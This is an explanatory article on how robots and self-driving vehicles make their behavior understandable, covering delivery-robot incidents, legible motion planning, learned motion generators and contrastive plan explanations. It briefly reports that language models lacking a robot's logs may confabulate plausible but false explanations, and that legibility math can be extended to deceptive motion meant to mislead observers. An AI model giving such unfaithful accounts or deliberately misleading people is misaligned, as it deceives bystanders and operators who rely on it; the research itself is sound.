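# How robots and self-driving cars explain their decisions to bystanders and operators

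## What does it mean for a robot to explain itself, and who needs the explanation?

Explainable robotics is the study of how robots and self-driving vehicles can make their behavior understandable to people. It deals with embodied agents, which are machines that sense and act in the physical world or in a simulation of it, such as robot arms, household robots, delivery robots and driverless cars. An explanation can be in words, such as a message on a supervisor's screen or a statement that a company publishes after an accident. It can also be a signal, such as a light or a turn of the wheels that shows where a robot is heading. People may fail to understand an explanation, or they may understand it and still form a false belief about why the machine acted as it did.

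A collision in California shows how much the need for explanation varies from one person to the next. On September 12, 2025, Mark Chaney, a disability advocate with cerebral palsy, was riding his mobility scooter along a sidewalk in West Hollywood when he encountered a food delivery robot. According to Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025), the robot kept swerving into his path and then braked suddenly, and the scooter ran into it. The motion "just seemed really intentional" to Chaney. Serve Robotics, which operates the robot, said its safety system predicts where pedestrians intend to go so that the robot can yield to them, but this time the system had put the robot in Chaney's way. The robot then sensed a person very close by and came to a full stop, its fail-safe state.

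### What each person needs to know, and how soon

Chaney was a bystander, a person near the agent who neither chose to use it nor controls it. He needed to know within a second or two which way the robot would go next and whether it would let him pass, which is too little time for an account of a prediction system. Streeter (2026), the company's head of safety, writes in *Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice* that people take under a second to respond to something like a stop sign when they are paying attention and up to two seconds when they are not.

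An operator directs or supervises the agent, or can take over from it. For a delivery robot, this is usually an employee at a remote screen. According to Streeter, when one of Serve's robots cannot get through or has hit a safety limit, the software flags the condition and a remote supervisor gives the robot corrective guidance. If the robot detects an impact, the supervisor also receives supporting context and can pass the case to an incident team. The supervisor has to work out from this information what the robot has detected, why it is not moving, and which command will free it without hurting anyone. Supervisors have limited attention for each robot. *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) reports that a single operator in Seoul can now supervise more than 20 robots, up from two or three when the service began.

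An accident investigator has days or weeks and needs far more detail: the sensor recordings, the prediction system's moment-to-moment output, the commands that reached the wheels, and whether a human was driving. In the West Hollywood case, Chaney says in Fox Business' *Man with cerebral palsy films delivery robot colliding with mobility scooter* that the robot backed into him after the collision. Ten days after the event, Dave and Chuck the Freak's *Food Delivery Robot Goes Rogue In California* (2025) relayed the company's statement that the robot never drove in reverse and was operating autonomously. A time-stamped record of wheel movements could settle whether the robot reversed.

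Timing also limits the form an explanation can take. Before and during an action, a bystander mostly has to rely on the robot's motion and signals. Streeter reports that pedestrians infer a Serve robot's direction by watching its wheels pivot, and that its eyes, headlights and LEDs are meant to show its presence and intent. Researchers use the word legibility for how quickly and surely an observer can infer a goal from motion alone. Words suit the operator's screen, where there is at least time to read a line of text, and the period after the action, when people want reasons. In West Hollywood, Chaney saw the robot's motion in time but inferred a purpose that, if the company is right, was the opposite of what its designers intended.

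### Where the behavior comes from

How much an investigator can find out depends on how the machine selects its actions. A policy is the rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. A programmer can write a policy by hand, for instance "if a person is closer than half a meter, stop." A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, using an explicit model of the available actions and a number, called a cost, that measures how undesirable each one is. A delivery robot's planner might compare squeezing past a café table with crossing the street and choose the option with the lower cost. In both cases, an engineer can identify the line of code or the cost that determined the robot's action.

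Engineers create a learned policy by training it. The policy is usually a neural network, and its behavior depends on numerical weights that nobody can read as rules. Fortune (2025) describes a robot in Los Angeles that froze in front of a pet baby goat, citing a talk by Serve's co-founder MJ Burk Chun. The case was so rare that standard training data had not prepared the system for it. Saying "there was a goat" is accurate but explains little, because a person would have walked around the goat. A better explanation would identify what was missing from the training data, which the robot's camera footage alone will not show.

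Working robots often mix these approaches. In June 2026 Streeter described a system in which learned models handle perception while a rule-based guardrail keeps the robot within fixed safety limits. Rojas reports that by December Serve had replaced its hand-coded navigation rules with a single learned policy that uses input from cameras and laser range-finders. The full stop in front of Chaney looks like something a short written rule could produce, and if one did, an engineer could explain the stop by citing the rule. The swerving is harder to explain because it came from a prediction about where a man on a scooter would go.

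### Convincing explanations and accurate ones

An explanation's plausibility is how convincing it is to a person, and its faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what produced the action. Chaney, who had watched it happen, found the explanation "The robot was trying to block him" plausible, but it was unfaithful if the company's account is right.

In Hollywood, a Serve robot drove through a crime scene after somebody lifted the police tape for it. The company said that a human operator was driving the robot remotely and chose to cross, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, an archive of failures involving AI. Anyone watching the video would suppose that the self-driving software had failed to recognize what the tape meant, because nothing visible on the street showed that a person had made the decision.

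Talking robots can also lead people to mistake a plausible explanation for a true one. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, warn that a language model without access to a robot's logs may confabulate, producing likely-sounding answers that have no connection to what the robot did. Such an answer may still satisfy the person who asked. Language models can write fluently whether or not what they write is true, so fluency is poor evidence of accuracy. Checking whether an answer is faithful to what the robot did requires separate tests on the robot itself.

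An explanation can be faithful even when the decision it describes was a bad one. In March 2026, a Serve robot crashed into a glass bus shelter in Chicago. According to the AI Incident Database's *Serve Robotics delivery robot* page, the company said that all three of the robot's sensor systems had failed to detect the wall. That explanation may be entirely faithful, and it was useful because the company could act on it. Serve later changed how its robots operate near bus shelters.

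An explanation can also be true but not detailed enough for the person who needs it. Several delivery robots from another company, Coco, jammed a Chicago sidewalk on August 31, 2026. Coco blamed a "deployment error" that had made them reroute simultaneously as they left their station, according to ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). That is probably enough for the runner who filmed the pile-up, but an investigator would still want to know what the error was and why one mistake could redirect several robots at once.

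### Trust and reliance

Explanations matter for safety largely because they change how much people trust a machine. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (Sanneman, 2020) follows the human-factors researchers John Lee and Katrina See in defining trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Calibrated trust matches the agent's actual reliability, and overtrust exceeds it. A scooter user overtrusts a delivery robot that sometimes swerves if they speed up alongside it, sure that it will keep going straight. Someone who crosses the road to avoid a robot that would have yielded trusts it too little.

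Reliance is behavior, and it can differ from the trust people report. The scooter user who accelerates past the robot is relying on it, whatever they later say on a questionnaire, and so is an operator who leaves it in control. Sanneman recommends measuring both reliance and reported trust, and argues that explanations should align trust with the machine's real capabilities. Many designers simply try to raise trust, which is good only if the machine is capable enough to justify it.

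She adds that trust in a robot should vary with its surroundings, because its reliability does. For example, a car trained on plenty of highway data but little city data deserves more trust on the highway. She also says that a robot may do its task well but explain it badly. Someone who watches a delivery robot complete a hundred trips learns something about how well it drives, but not whether its explanations accurately reflect how it makes decisions.

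### What people ask, and when they want an answer

Surprise is a large part of why people want explanations. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) surveyed 33 students, researchers and faculty members about a kitchen robot. In one scenario, a user asks the robot to load the cups from the table into the dishwasher. The robot is near the table, but it first goes to the dishwasher and opens it, because it cannot open the door while holding anything. Participants read at least three such scenarios, rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation.

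Each additional point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.30 (95% confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). For someone with a 50% chance of wanting one, one more point would raise that chance to about 77%. The 120 answers came from only 33 people, so the true uncertainty may be wider than the interval suggests, but the direction of the effect is hardly in doubt. The same participants rated the usefulness of six kinds of explanation, again out of 5. Explanations that gave the key facts behind the action averaged 4.38. Adding a redundant action lowered the score to 4.06, and a long list of the robot's current beliefs scored 3.88. Explanations that named only the action scored 1.53, and those that named only the overall goal scored 1.59.

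Wang and colleagues turned the finding about surprise into a procedure. For every action, the robot's software keeps a list of the actions a given user expects next. If the next action is not on the list, the robot explains it, and the software adds it to the list so the user does not hear the same explanation again.

The best source on the range of questions people ask robots is a dataset that Wachowiak and colleagues collected from 100 online participants. Each participant watched four or five short videos of robots doing housework and read two written reports of chores a robot had done while its owner was out. These came from a pool of 15 videos, most cut from company and laboratory demonstrations, and seven reports. After each one, participants wrote four questions that the robot should be able to answer about its behavior and rated how important an answer was to them. This yielded 1,893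 usable questions, which one researcher sorted into 12 categories. A second person re-sorted a sample of 96 and agreed with the first on 79%.

| Category | Share | What people wanted to know |
|---|---|---|
| Execution details | 21.4% | What the robot did, with which objects, and how |
| Abilities | 12.6% | Whether it can do other tasks, or do this one differently |
| Task assessment | 10.7% | How well the task went and how hard it was |
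| Why | 9.8% | Reasons for an action, or for not taking another |
| Environment | 8.1% | The condition and availability of things in the home |
| Time | 6.5% | How long, when and how often |
| How did you know | 6.4% | Where the robot's knowledge came from |
| Mental state | 6.2% | Its beliefs, emotions and opinions |
| Potential issues | 6.1% | What it would do if something went wrong |
| How did you decide | 5.4% | How it settled details and priorities |
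| Future actions | 4.3% | What it will do next and whether it needs help |
| Technical details | 2.7% | How it works and who controls it |

Most research on explanation has focused on why-questions, but these made up about a tenth of the total and ranked second from bottom in importance, at 3.58 out of 5. Questions about potential issues ranked highest, at 4.01. The gap is statistically reliable but modest. It is smaller than the variation between participants in their general level of rating (a standard deviation of 0.58).

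Why-questions probably also ranked low partly because most of the videos showed a robot doing its job without incident, and people have less reason to ask why when nothing surprises them. Chaney would surely have asked why first. The participants were also imagining that they owned the robots, so we can learn little from the dataset about what a bystander would ask. The question that mattered most at the Hollywood crime scene, who was in control, belongs to the smallest category in the table.

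People ask different questions depending on how much experience they have with robots. Execution details accounted for 23.3% of the questions from people with little experience and 15.7% from more experienced people, who asked more about potential issues. Questions about execution details were also more common when people read a written report (36% of responses) than when they watched a video (16%). An operator who returns to a finished job is more like the reader of a report, and may first need a plain record of what happened.

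People often expect robots to explain their actions in mental terms. Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, showed 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three robots: a wheeled machine with a gripper, a small humanoid, or a robot that closely resembles a woman. Each participant wrote the explanation they would expect from that robot for ten household actions, which gave 1,800 answers. The share that referred to mental capacities was 64% for the wheeled machine, 72% for the humanoid and 74% for the most human-like robot. The correlation with appearance was small (0.176), and the analysis did not correct for the number of tests. The high share for even the wheeled machine is more striking, though the coding was generous and counted "The fridge was empty" as a mental explanation because the robot must have perceived it. Only four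 answers mentioned feelings.

Kopecka and Such caution that the explanation people expect may not be the one they would prefer or find most useful. The kitchen survey gives some support for this. Purposes alone, such as "to keep the plant healthy," were among the common types of explanation that people expected from a robot, but Wang and colleagues' participants rated an explanation that stated only the goal nearly useless.

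## How can a robot's movement show what it is about to do?

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) defines two properties of a robot's movement. Legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the robot's goal work it out early. Motion is predictable when it matches how someone who already knows the goal would expect the robot to get there.

A robot sometimes has to move in an unexpected way to make its goal clear. Suppose two cups stand side by side and a robot reaches for the right one. If its hand moves straight towards the cup, for much of the way it could seem to be reaching for the left one. Swinging out to the right first makes the left cup an unlikely target, but anyone who already knew the goal would find the detour odd. Roboticists had tended to assume that moving as people expect would also make a robot's intentions clear, which is true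 when only one goal fits the motion. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare the difference to handwriting. People write a diary in their usual hand and a note for someone else more carefully, and a friend who opened the diary would not expect the careful writing.

### A formula for the observer's guess

To plan legible motion, a robot's software must estimate what an observer will conclude. Dragan and Srinivasa base this estimate on the principle of rational action, an idea from developmental psychology that people interpret other people's actions as efficient ways of reaching a goal. Experiments suggest that people interpret robots' actions the same way.

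The model assigns every path a cost C, such as its length. The path to a goal with the lowest cost is the most predictable. An observer would not be very surprised by a slightly longer path, so the model makes the probability of a path proportional to exp(−C). Each extra unit of cost makes a path about 2.7 times less likely.

Suppose the observer has watched the hand move from its start S to a point Q. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal G is proportional to its prior probability P(G), which is how likely it seemed before the robot moved, times the probability of seeing this opening stretch if G were the goal. That second quantity is the share of all paths from S to G, weighted by their probabilities, that begin with the stretch observed. Adding up every possible path is impractical, so the working formula uses only the cheapest path from each point. If V(Q,G) is the cost of the cheapest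 path from Q to G, then:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−[C(path so far) + V(Q,G) − V(S,G)])

The expression in square brackets is the wasted effort, which is the effort the robot has already used plus the least it still needs to reach G, minus the least it could have used for the whole trip. The more effort the path would waste if the robot were heading for G, the less probable G becomes. Dividing by the total for all the goals makes the probabilities add up to 1.

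A legibility score for a whole path is a weighted average over time of the probability of the true goal:

legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is largest at the start, when the observer most needs the information, because near the end almost any path makes the goal obvious. A common choice for f(t) is the time remaining.

### A worked example

In this example, the robot's hand starts at (0,0), with one object at (−2,10) and another at (2,10), and the robot wants the object on the right. Shorter paths count as better, and the observer initially considers both objects equally likely to be the target. Both objects are 10.20 units from the start, so only the remaining distance to each one affects the comparison.

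Halfway along the straight path, at (1,5), the hand is 5.10 units from the right object and 5.83 from the left one. A path through this point is therefore 0.73 units longer if it ends at the left object than if it ends at the right one. This makes the probability that the hand is reaching for the right object 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.73)), or about 0.68.

If the hand instead travels through (3,5) in two straight legs, at that point it is 5.10 units from the right object and 7.07 from the left one. The difference is 1.97, and the probability of the right object rises to about 0.88. The whole path is 10.93 units long, which is 0.73 units, or about 7%, longer than the straight one. The same detour would add 2.70 units to a trip to the left object.

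Each path's score combines the probability sampled at four heights, with weights that fall from 4 to 1, on the assumption that the hand moves up the table at a steady rate.

| Height of the hand | Weight | Straight path | Bowed path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| 7.5 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Weighted average | | 0.59 | 0.67 |

These probabilities depend on the unit of cost. Doubling every distance in the example would raise the 0.68 to 0.81, because the same detour would then count as stronger evidence. Somebody has to choose a scale that matches how much people read into small deviations. The probabilities also depend on what the cost measures. For tabletop reaching, Dragan and her colleagues used the squared speed of the motion added up over time, which had produced motion that people found predictable in earlier tests.

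A bigger problem is that the probability keeps rising as the path bends further. A route through (6,5) would raise it to 0.95 at that point, but would be 39% longer than the straight path and would probably look bizarre. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how unpredictable a path may become while the planner searches for a more legible one. They call the permitted range a trust region, within which the model's assumptions about observers still hold.

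### What happened when people watched

In the original experiments, novices watched online videos of a simulated point, a two-armed robot called HERB, and a human moving toward one of two objects. The results confirmed that legibility and predictability can conflict in practice as well as in the mathematics. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) then tested the limit on exaggeration. Exaggeration within the trust region significantly improved viewers' ability to identify the goal, but beyond that region viewers found the motion confusing and became significantly less confident that they knew what the robot intended.

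In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people fill tea orders alongside a two-armed robot, which is harder than watching a video. The robot fetched one of four colored cups, and the participant had to work out which one from the arm's motion and collect ingredients from the bins of the same color. Each participant did the task three times, once with each of three kinds of motion, in varying sequence. Functional motion reached the cup without hitting anything but took no account of the person watching. Predictable and legible motion were planned as described above. All the motions took the same amount of time. The main test was the third tea order, when the two remaining cups stood close together and far from the robot.

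Participants identified the cup 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. They were much slower with functional motion than with either of the others. However, the researchers deliberately chose the least legible of several functional paths, so this result probably overstates how bad such motion usually is. For the first order, when the cups stood well apart, legible and predictable motion worked equally well.

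The time saved with legible motion did not make the whole task significantly faster than with predictable motion (p = 0.27), partly because some participants guessed the cup early but then looked back at the arm to make sure. Twelve of the 18 participants preferred the legible motion, but their ratings of trust and safety did not differ significantly between the two.

Participants also tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable than the predictable one. Some even described the predictable motion as inefficient, though it was the more direct and efficient of the two. Dragan and colleagues suspected that people were rationalizing, so they ran an online follow-up in which 16 people did not have to guess a goal. These participants imagined the motion they would expect, then compared it with videos of both kinds. They chose the predictable motion about 70% of the time. People seem to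 confuse motion that helped them with motion they expected, so a questionnaire completed after a shared task is a poor way to find out what they expected beforehand.

### Clutter and the observer's position

Adding a third object at (6,10) to the two in the example above makes the bowed path misleading, because (3,5) lies on the straight line to the new object. At that point, the true goal's probability is only 0.31, while the new object's is 0.65. The straight path would give the true goal a higher probability, 0.48. A planner that accounted for the third object would choose a different route, but each additional object leaves less room for a detour that points to only one of them.

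*Through the Clutter* (Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 40 participants could tell which object a Baxter robot, a two-armed humanoid, was reaching for. One robot faced five objects in a row, and another faced 20 crowded together. After each section of the motion, participants ranked the five objects they thought were the most likely targets. Their first choices were significantly farther from the true target in the crowded setup. The study also compared a leading legible planner with a new one that steers the arm away from nearby objects. The two performed about equally well with five objects, but the new planner was significantly better with 20. A test on a tidy table is therefore a poor guide to which planner to use in a real kitchen. Participants also disliked sharp turns and sudden stops, and some wanted the leading planner to move the arm directly to the object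 instead of hovering above the table.

How clear a movement is also depends on where the observer stands. A swing to the right is obvious from the front but hard to see from the right-hand end of the table, because the hand is moving toward the observer. *Legibot* (Amirian, Abrini and Chetouani, 2024) addresses this problem for a robot that delivers items in a restaurant. Its planner first predicts the path an observer would expect the robot to take to each possible customer. It then favors a path that resembles the expected route to the intended customer and differs from the others. It counts only the parts of the path within the observer's field of view, assumed to be 120 degrees wide, and favors paths that keep the robot in sight.

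In an online study, 132 participants watched from a customer's position as a simulated robot made deliveries, and said whom it was approaching. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gave more weight to early correct answers, the confidence interval was 0.75 to 0.85 for the legible planner and 0.5 to 0.6 for an ordinary planner. The improvement came in the first half of the route, and viewers did about equally well with either planner from halfway to three quarters of the way.

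The same planner sometimes made the robot zig-zag so that its route would not resemble the routes to other customers. Amirian and colleagues also cite earlier work in which routes tailored to one person helped that person infer the robot's goal but could make it harder for others to do so. This would be a serious problem on a busy sidewalk, where bystanders approach a delivery robot from every direction.

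### Measures that disagree

Researchers have proposed many ways to score legibility besides the one above. In *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) compared ten of them with people's guesses. They designed eight arm movements by hand, without using any of the scoring methods, whereas earlier studies usually had a planner produce its best path and then showed that viewers preferred it or understood it better than some alternative. Each of 640 people recruited online watched one movement in four clips, which stopped 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the way through. After each clip, they guessed which of three objects the arm would pick up. The researchers then judged the ten scores against the share of correct guesses.

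Most of the scores correlated only moderately with people's guesses, at around 0.5 on a scale where 1 means that the scores and the guesses rank the clips in the same order. The best match came from a method that uses people's guesses as an input, so it takes about as much work as running the experiment. Some scores correlated negatively with the guesses. These came from methods that subtract points for long paths, even though longer clips were usually easier to interpret. Most of the methods agreed fairly well with one another, but Dragan's measure had only a low or medium correlation with the rest, although it matched people's guesses about as well as they did.

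In a second experiment, 102 people watched the first half of two simulated movements from one of three angles. The viewing angle affected how often they guessed correctly, but eight of the ten scores did not account for it. Dragan's measure also ranked the two movements in the wrong order, with the straighter one first. Two movements are very little evidence, and the researchers had not tuned any of the methods to the task. Still, a robot with a high legibility score may be only somewhat easier for people to understand.

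### Legible motion from learned generators

Recent work builds legibility into diffusion models, which are neural networks that learn to remove noise from examples. Starting from random noise, such a model can produce a new path similar to those in its training data. Engineers use these models to learn robot motion from demonstrations without writing a scoring rule for every task. Some demonstrations reveal the goal more clearly than others, so engineers need to steer the model toward the clearer ones. Legibility Diffuser, an early system, does this by pushing each path away from the object that is not the robot's goal.

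In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) add a setting that runs from −1 for highly ambiguous motion to 1 for highly legible motion. They calculate the probability of each goal at every point in the workspace from the point's distance to that goal, ignoring speed. They use these probabilities to rank a large set of curved training paths. One network learns to draw a path with the requested ranking, and another turns the path into robot actions. In a simulated task with a robot arm and two blocks, the system scored 3.88 at its top setting on a measure of how well the path keeps away from the wrong block, compared with 3.85 for Legibility Diffuser and 3.05 for an ordinary diffusion model.

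A robot needs to exaggerate its movement only when its goal is not already obvious. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides when to exaggerate. It draws an ellipse that covers much of the space between the robot's hand and the target. If another object lies inside the ellipse, the system switches on a small network trained on the most legible fifth of the demonstrations. Otherwise it uses one trained on the most efficient fifth. The main diffusion model stays the same in both cases.

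The table gives the results for a simulated arm reaching for one of two blocks. Separation measures how well the path keeps away from the other block, and efficiency is higher for shorter paths. Both are scaled against the training demonstrations.

| System | Separation, ambiguous scene | Efficiency, ambiguous scene | Separation, clear scene | Efficiency, clear scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion model | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
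| Legibility Diffuser | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Jacquet Crétides and colleagues | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.80 |

Legibility Diffuser keeps the arm farthest from the wrong block, but its motions are much less efficient, even when nobody could mistake the goal. The researchers had to rebuild it because the original code was not available. The new system lets the arm pass somewhat closer to the wrong block in ambiguous scenes and takes short paths in clear ones. It also worked on a real arm, where computing a motion took about five seconds. That delay may be acceptable at a workbench, but it is too long for a pedestrian who has to react within a second or two.

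Neither team tested its system on people. Both used geometric measures of legibility, and Wallkotter and colleagues give good reason to doubt that people guess a robot's goal correspondingly better when its score is higher. Both systems also receive the goal as an input, but a learned policy that turns camera images directly into wheel commands may have no separate goal that a designer could make more visible.

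Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, propose learning what people expect instead of assuming a cost function. Their method would start with demonstrations of how people want the robot to move toward a known goal. It would then use supervisors' interventions as further evidence, so a motion they often interrupt would count as less predictable. The researchers have not yet tested the idea in an experiment, and it depends on people intervening for consistent reasons.

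### Does legible motion help people correct a robot?

An operator who can see early that a robot is heading for the wrong place should be able to stop it sooner. Wang, Wang and colleagues at Yale tested this in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) with 60 people, who each supervised a robot arm through 64 placements. The arm was meant to place colored shapes into holes of the same color, and participants could guide it by hand whenever they thought it was going wrong. Without correction, the robot would succeed 75% of the time for half the participants and 25% of the time for the other half. Within each half, the motion was legible, predictable or deliberately misleading. Participants believed that the robot was learning from their corrections, but it was following a fixed script.

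Contrary to their expectations, the researchers found no evidence that legible motion made corrections earlier or more accurate. When the robot was the more competent one, people made their first correction after 13.6 seconds on average with legible motion and 13.5 seconds with predictable motion. With only ten people in each of the six groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

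The robot's competence clearly affected how people corrected it, but in the opposite direction from what the researchers had expected. People failed to correct 11.3% of the less competent robot's mistakes, but only 2.8% of the more competent one's. They also made unnecessary corrections in 9.8% of the cases where the more competent robot would have succeeded, compared with 2.0% for the less competent one. The researchers suggest that people hold a capable robot to a high standard and step in at the first sign of trouble, but let a poor one continue until it is obviously about to fail.

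The kinds of mistakes the arm was set up to make may help explain why legibility did not matter. In half of the planned failures, the arm was going to put the shape in a hole of the wrong color, which legible motion could reveal early. In the other half, it was going to miss the holes and set the shape down near the correct one. Exaggerated motion can show whether the arm is heading for the red hole or the blue one, but it is much less useful for distinguishing the red hole from a spot right next to it.

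In general, people who used more force to correct the robot also tended to place the shape more precisely, although the link was weak. For the less competent robot, this link was significantly weaker with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = 0.0075). Some methods for teaching robots through corrections assume that people trade effort against precision. If legible motion weakens that relationship, a robot using such a method could learn the wrong thing from a hard push.

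### A goal without a reason

An operator who shares control with a robot may need to know which goal the robot has inferred from their commands. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) applies legibility to this case. The robot's motion shows the inferred goal, and the amount of control it takes over signals how certain the inference is. The operator can see from this that the robot has inferred the wrong goal, but not which command caused the error.

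When a robot's motion does not make its purpose clear, people readily assume one. In the tea experiment, the functional motion came from a planner that searches partly at random, yet participants said that the robot had "tricked" them or seemed to have its own agenda. Mark Chaney similarly saw intention in the swerving of the delivery robot that blocked his scooter. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) extends the same mathematics to deceptive motion, which is designed to make observers infer the wrong goal.

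Even when a robot's motion is perfectly legible and not deceptive, it shows only where the robot is going, not why. If an arm swings wide to the right, a person can tell early that it will pick up the blue cup, but not whether the customer ordered the blue one, the red one was cracked, or the robot's camera misread the color.

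## How can a planner explain why it chose one plan over another?

A person who wants to understand why a robot is taking a particular route needs to know what else it could have done and why those options were worse. A planner is well suited to providing this information because it compares alternatives using a model that engineers have written down.

The model describes the world as a set of states. A state might record where the robot is and which doors are open. Each action has preconditions that must be true before the robot can perform it, effects that change the state, and a cost, such as the time it takes. A planning problem adds a starting state and a goal. A plan is optimal if no other plan that reaches the goal has a lower total cost.

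Suppose a search robot has to reach a room in a damaged building. Its operator is outside with an old floor plan and expects it to use the main corridor, which should take 5 minutes. Instead, the robot sets off through the loading bay, which takes 12. The robot's map shows five changes that the operator doesn't know about: rubble, a collapsed floor, a fallen ceiling, a hole in a wall and a flood.

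| Route | Operator's floor plan | Robot's map |
|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 5 minutes | 15 minutes, including 10 to clear rubble |
| Kitchen | 8 minutes | Impassable, because the floor has collapsed |
| Loading bay | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Basement | 20 minutes | Impassable, because the ceiling has fallen in |
| Courtyard | No way in through the wall | A hole in the wall, but the courtyard is flooded |

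Without the flood, the courtyard route would take 6 minutes.

People can check some of a planner's explanations if it uses an explicit model. If the robot's software reports that the corridor would take 15 minutes, anyone with the robot's map can add up the times without knowing how the planner searched for its plan. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, separate explanations of the model from explanations of the search algorithm, which mainly help programmers. They also give two reasons why a person may not see that a plan is good. The person can't work through all the options as a planner can, or has a different picture of the task, as the search robot's operator does.

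One well-known kind of explanation traces what an action is for. For example, the robot opens the loading-bay door so it can drive through, and it drives through to reach the room on the other side. This justifies the action as part of the plan, but it doesn't tell the operator why the robot didn't take the corridor instead.

### Planning the alternative

"Why the loading bay rather than the main corridor?" is a contrastive question. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) answer such questions by having the planner produce the alternative plan.

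Their software takes the planning problem, the current plan and the person's question, and turns the question into a constraint. To make the robot use the corridor, for example, it adds a new fact, "has used the corridor," which only that action can make true, and includes this fact in the goal. The original planner then solves the altered problem. A separate program checks the new plan against the original model, and the person sees the two plans side by side, with the differences and costs highlighted. They can then ask about either plan and add further constraints.

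In the new plan, the search robot clears the rubble and reaches the room after 15 minutes. The operator can see that the corridor is 3 minutes slower and, from the clearing action, that the corridor has rubble in it. The answer can leave out the kitchen, the basement and the courtyard. If the operator next asks about the kitchen, the planner will find no plan, and the method doesn't explain why. The operator may not be able to tell whether the route is impossible or the planner ran out of time.

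Krarup and colleagues describe a warehouse where two robots, Tom and Jerry, move pallets to shelves in about 20 minutes. A user asks why Tom doesn't pick up the second pallet, since he passes it early on. With that action added, the plan takes about 23.5 minutes. Forcing an action into a plan can produce a useless answer. When the user asks why Tom doesn't set up a particular shelf, the planner adds a short detour in which Tom sets it up, but neither robot uses it. A stricter constraint requires the action to contribute to a goal, and the resulting plan takes 29 minutes.

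The researchers chose this approach after asking 15 people what they wanted to know about three plans. Of the 168 questions, 157 began with "why," compared with only about a tenth in Wachowiak and colleagues' household-robot dataset. Participants in the warehouse study already understood the model, so they probably had less to ask about what the robots could do. The researchers classed 151 of the questions as contrastive, but this depends partly on interpretation. For example, the largest group, with 75 questions, asked why an action was in the plan, and the researchers assumed the unstated alternative was leaving it out.

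Replanning has to be quick if people are to ask several questions in a row. In a test with 840 randomly generated questions about 12 benchmark problems, the planner failed to find an alternative plan for 86 of the questions within the time limit, which was three minutes, or six for one hard problem. On every problem, the median question added less than 4 seconds to the planning time.

The planner used in these tests doesn't always find the best plan. On the harder problems, many of the random constraints led to a better plan than the original, so someone who asks "why not B?" may discover that B is better. If the planner returns a worse plan for B, that doesn't prove B is the worse choice, because the planner may have missed a better way of doing it.

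In a second study, 20 volunteers used the system to understand the warehouse plan. Half saw the highlighted comparison of plans and costs, and the others saw only the two plans side by side. The first group asked more questions (an average of 5.1, against 3.7) and was more satisfied with the explanations (a median rating of 4 out of 5, against 3). The reported p-value, about 0.0000001, is too small for a comparison of 20 people unless the test treated each person's several ratings as independent, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. Both groups received alternative plans, so the study supports highlighting the differences but can't show whether contrastive explanations are better than other kinds. Some participants still wanted the system to give the reasoning behind an action.

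The interface in that study limited people to a fixed set of question forms. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes a more recent system that uses a language model to mediate between the person and the planner.

### Shorter answers and broken rules

Software can also use a contrastive question to decide what to leave out of its explanation. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studies programs that choose among prewritten ways of reaching a goal, based on their recorded beliefs and preferences. In one example, an agent gets its own staff card to fetch free coffee from a kitchen. A full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts, including that a colleague with coffee in her office was away and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If the question is why the agent didn't get a colleague's card instead, two parts are enough: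 it had its own card, and its program ranks that option higher.

Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred contrastive answers and that these answers increased trust and perceived understanding. But giving an explanation had no clear benefit over giving none, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none. Designers therefore can't assume that adding true information will help.

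A planner can also compare alternatives by the rules they would break. In Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues' *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (2019), a robot shops for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but it can afford only one. One rule requires it to leave the store with everything the person wants. Another, which always takes priority, forbids it to leave with anything it hasn't paid for, so the robot buys the glasses and breaks the first rule by leaving without the watch.

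If someone asks why the robot didn't take both the glasses and the watch, the software constructs a plan in which it does. This plan includes stealing the glasses, so the software's answer is that taking both would have broken a more important rule. If the person asks why the robot bought the glasses, the software finds that buying the watch would have been just as good and reports this.

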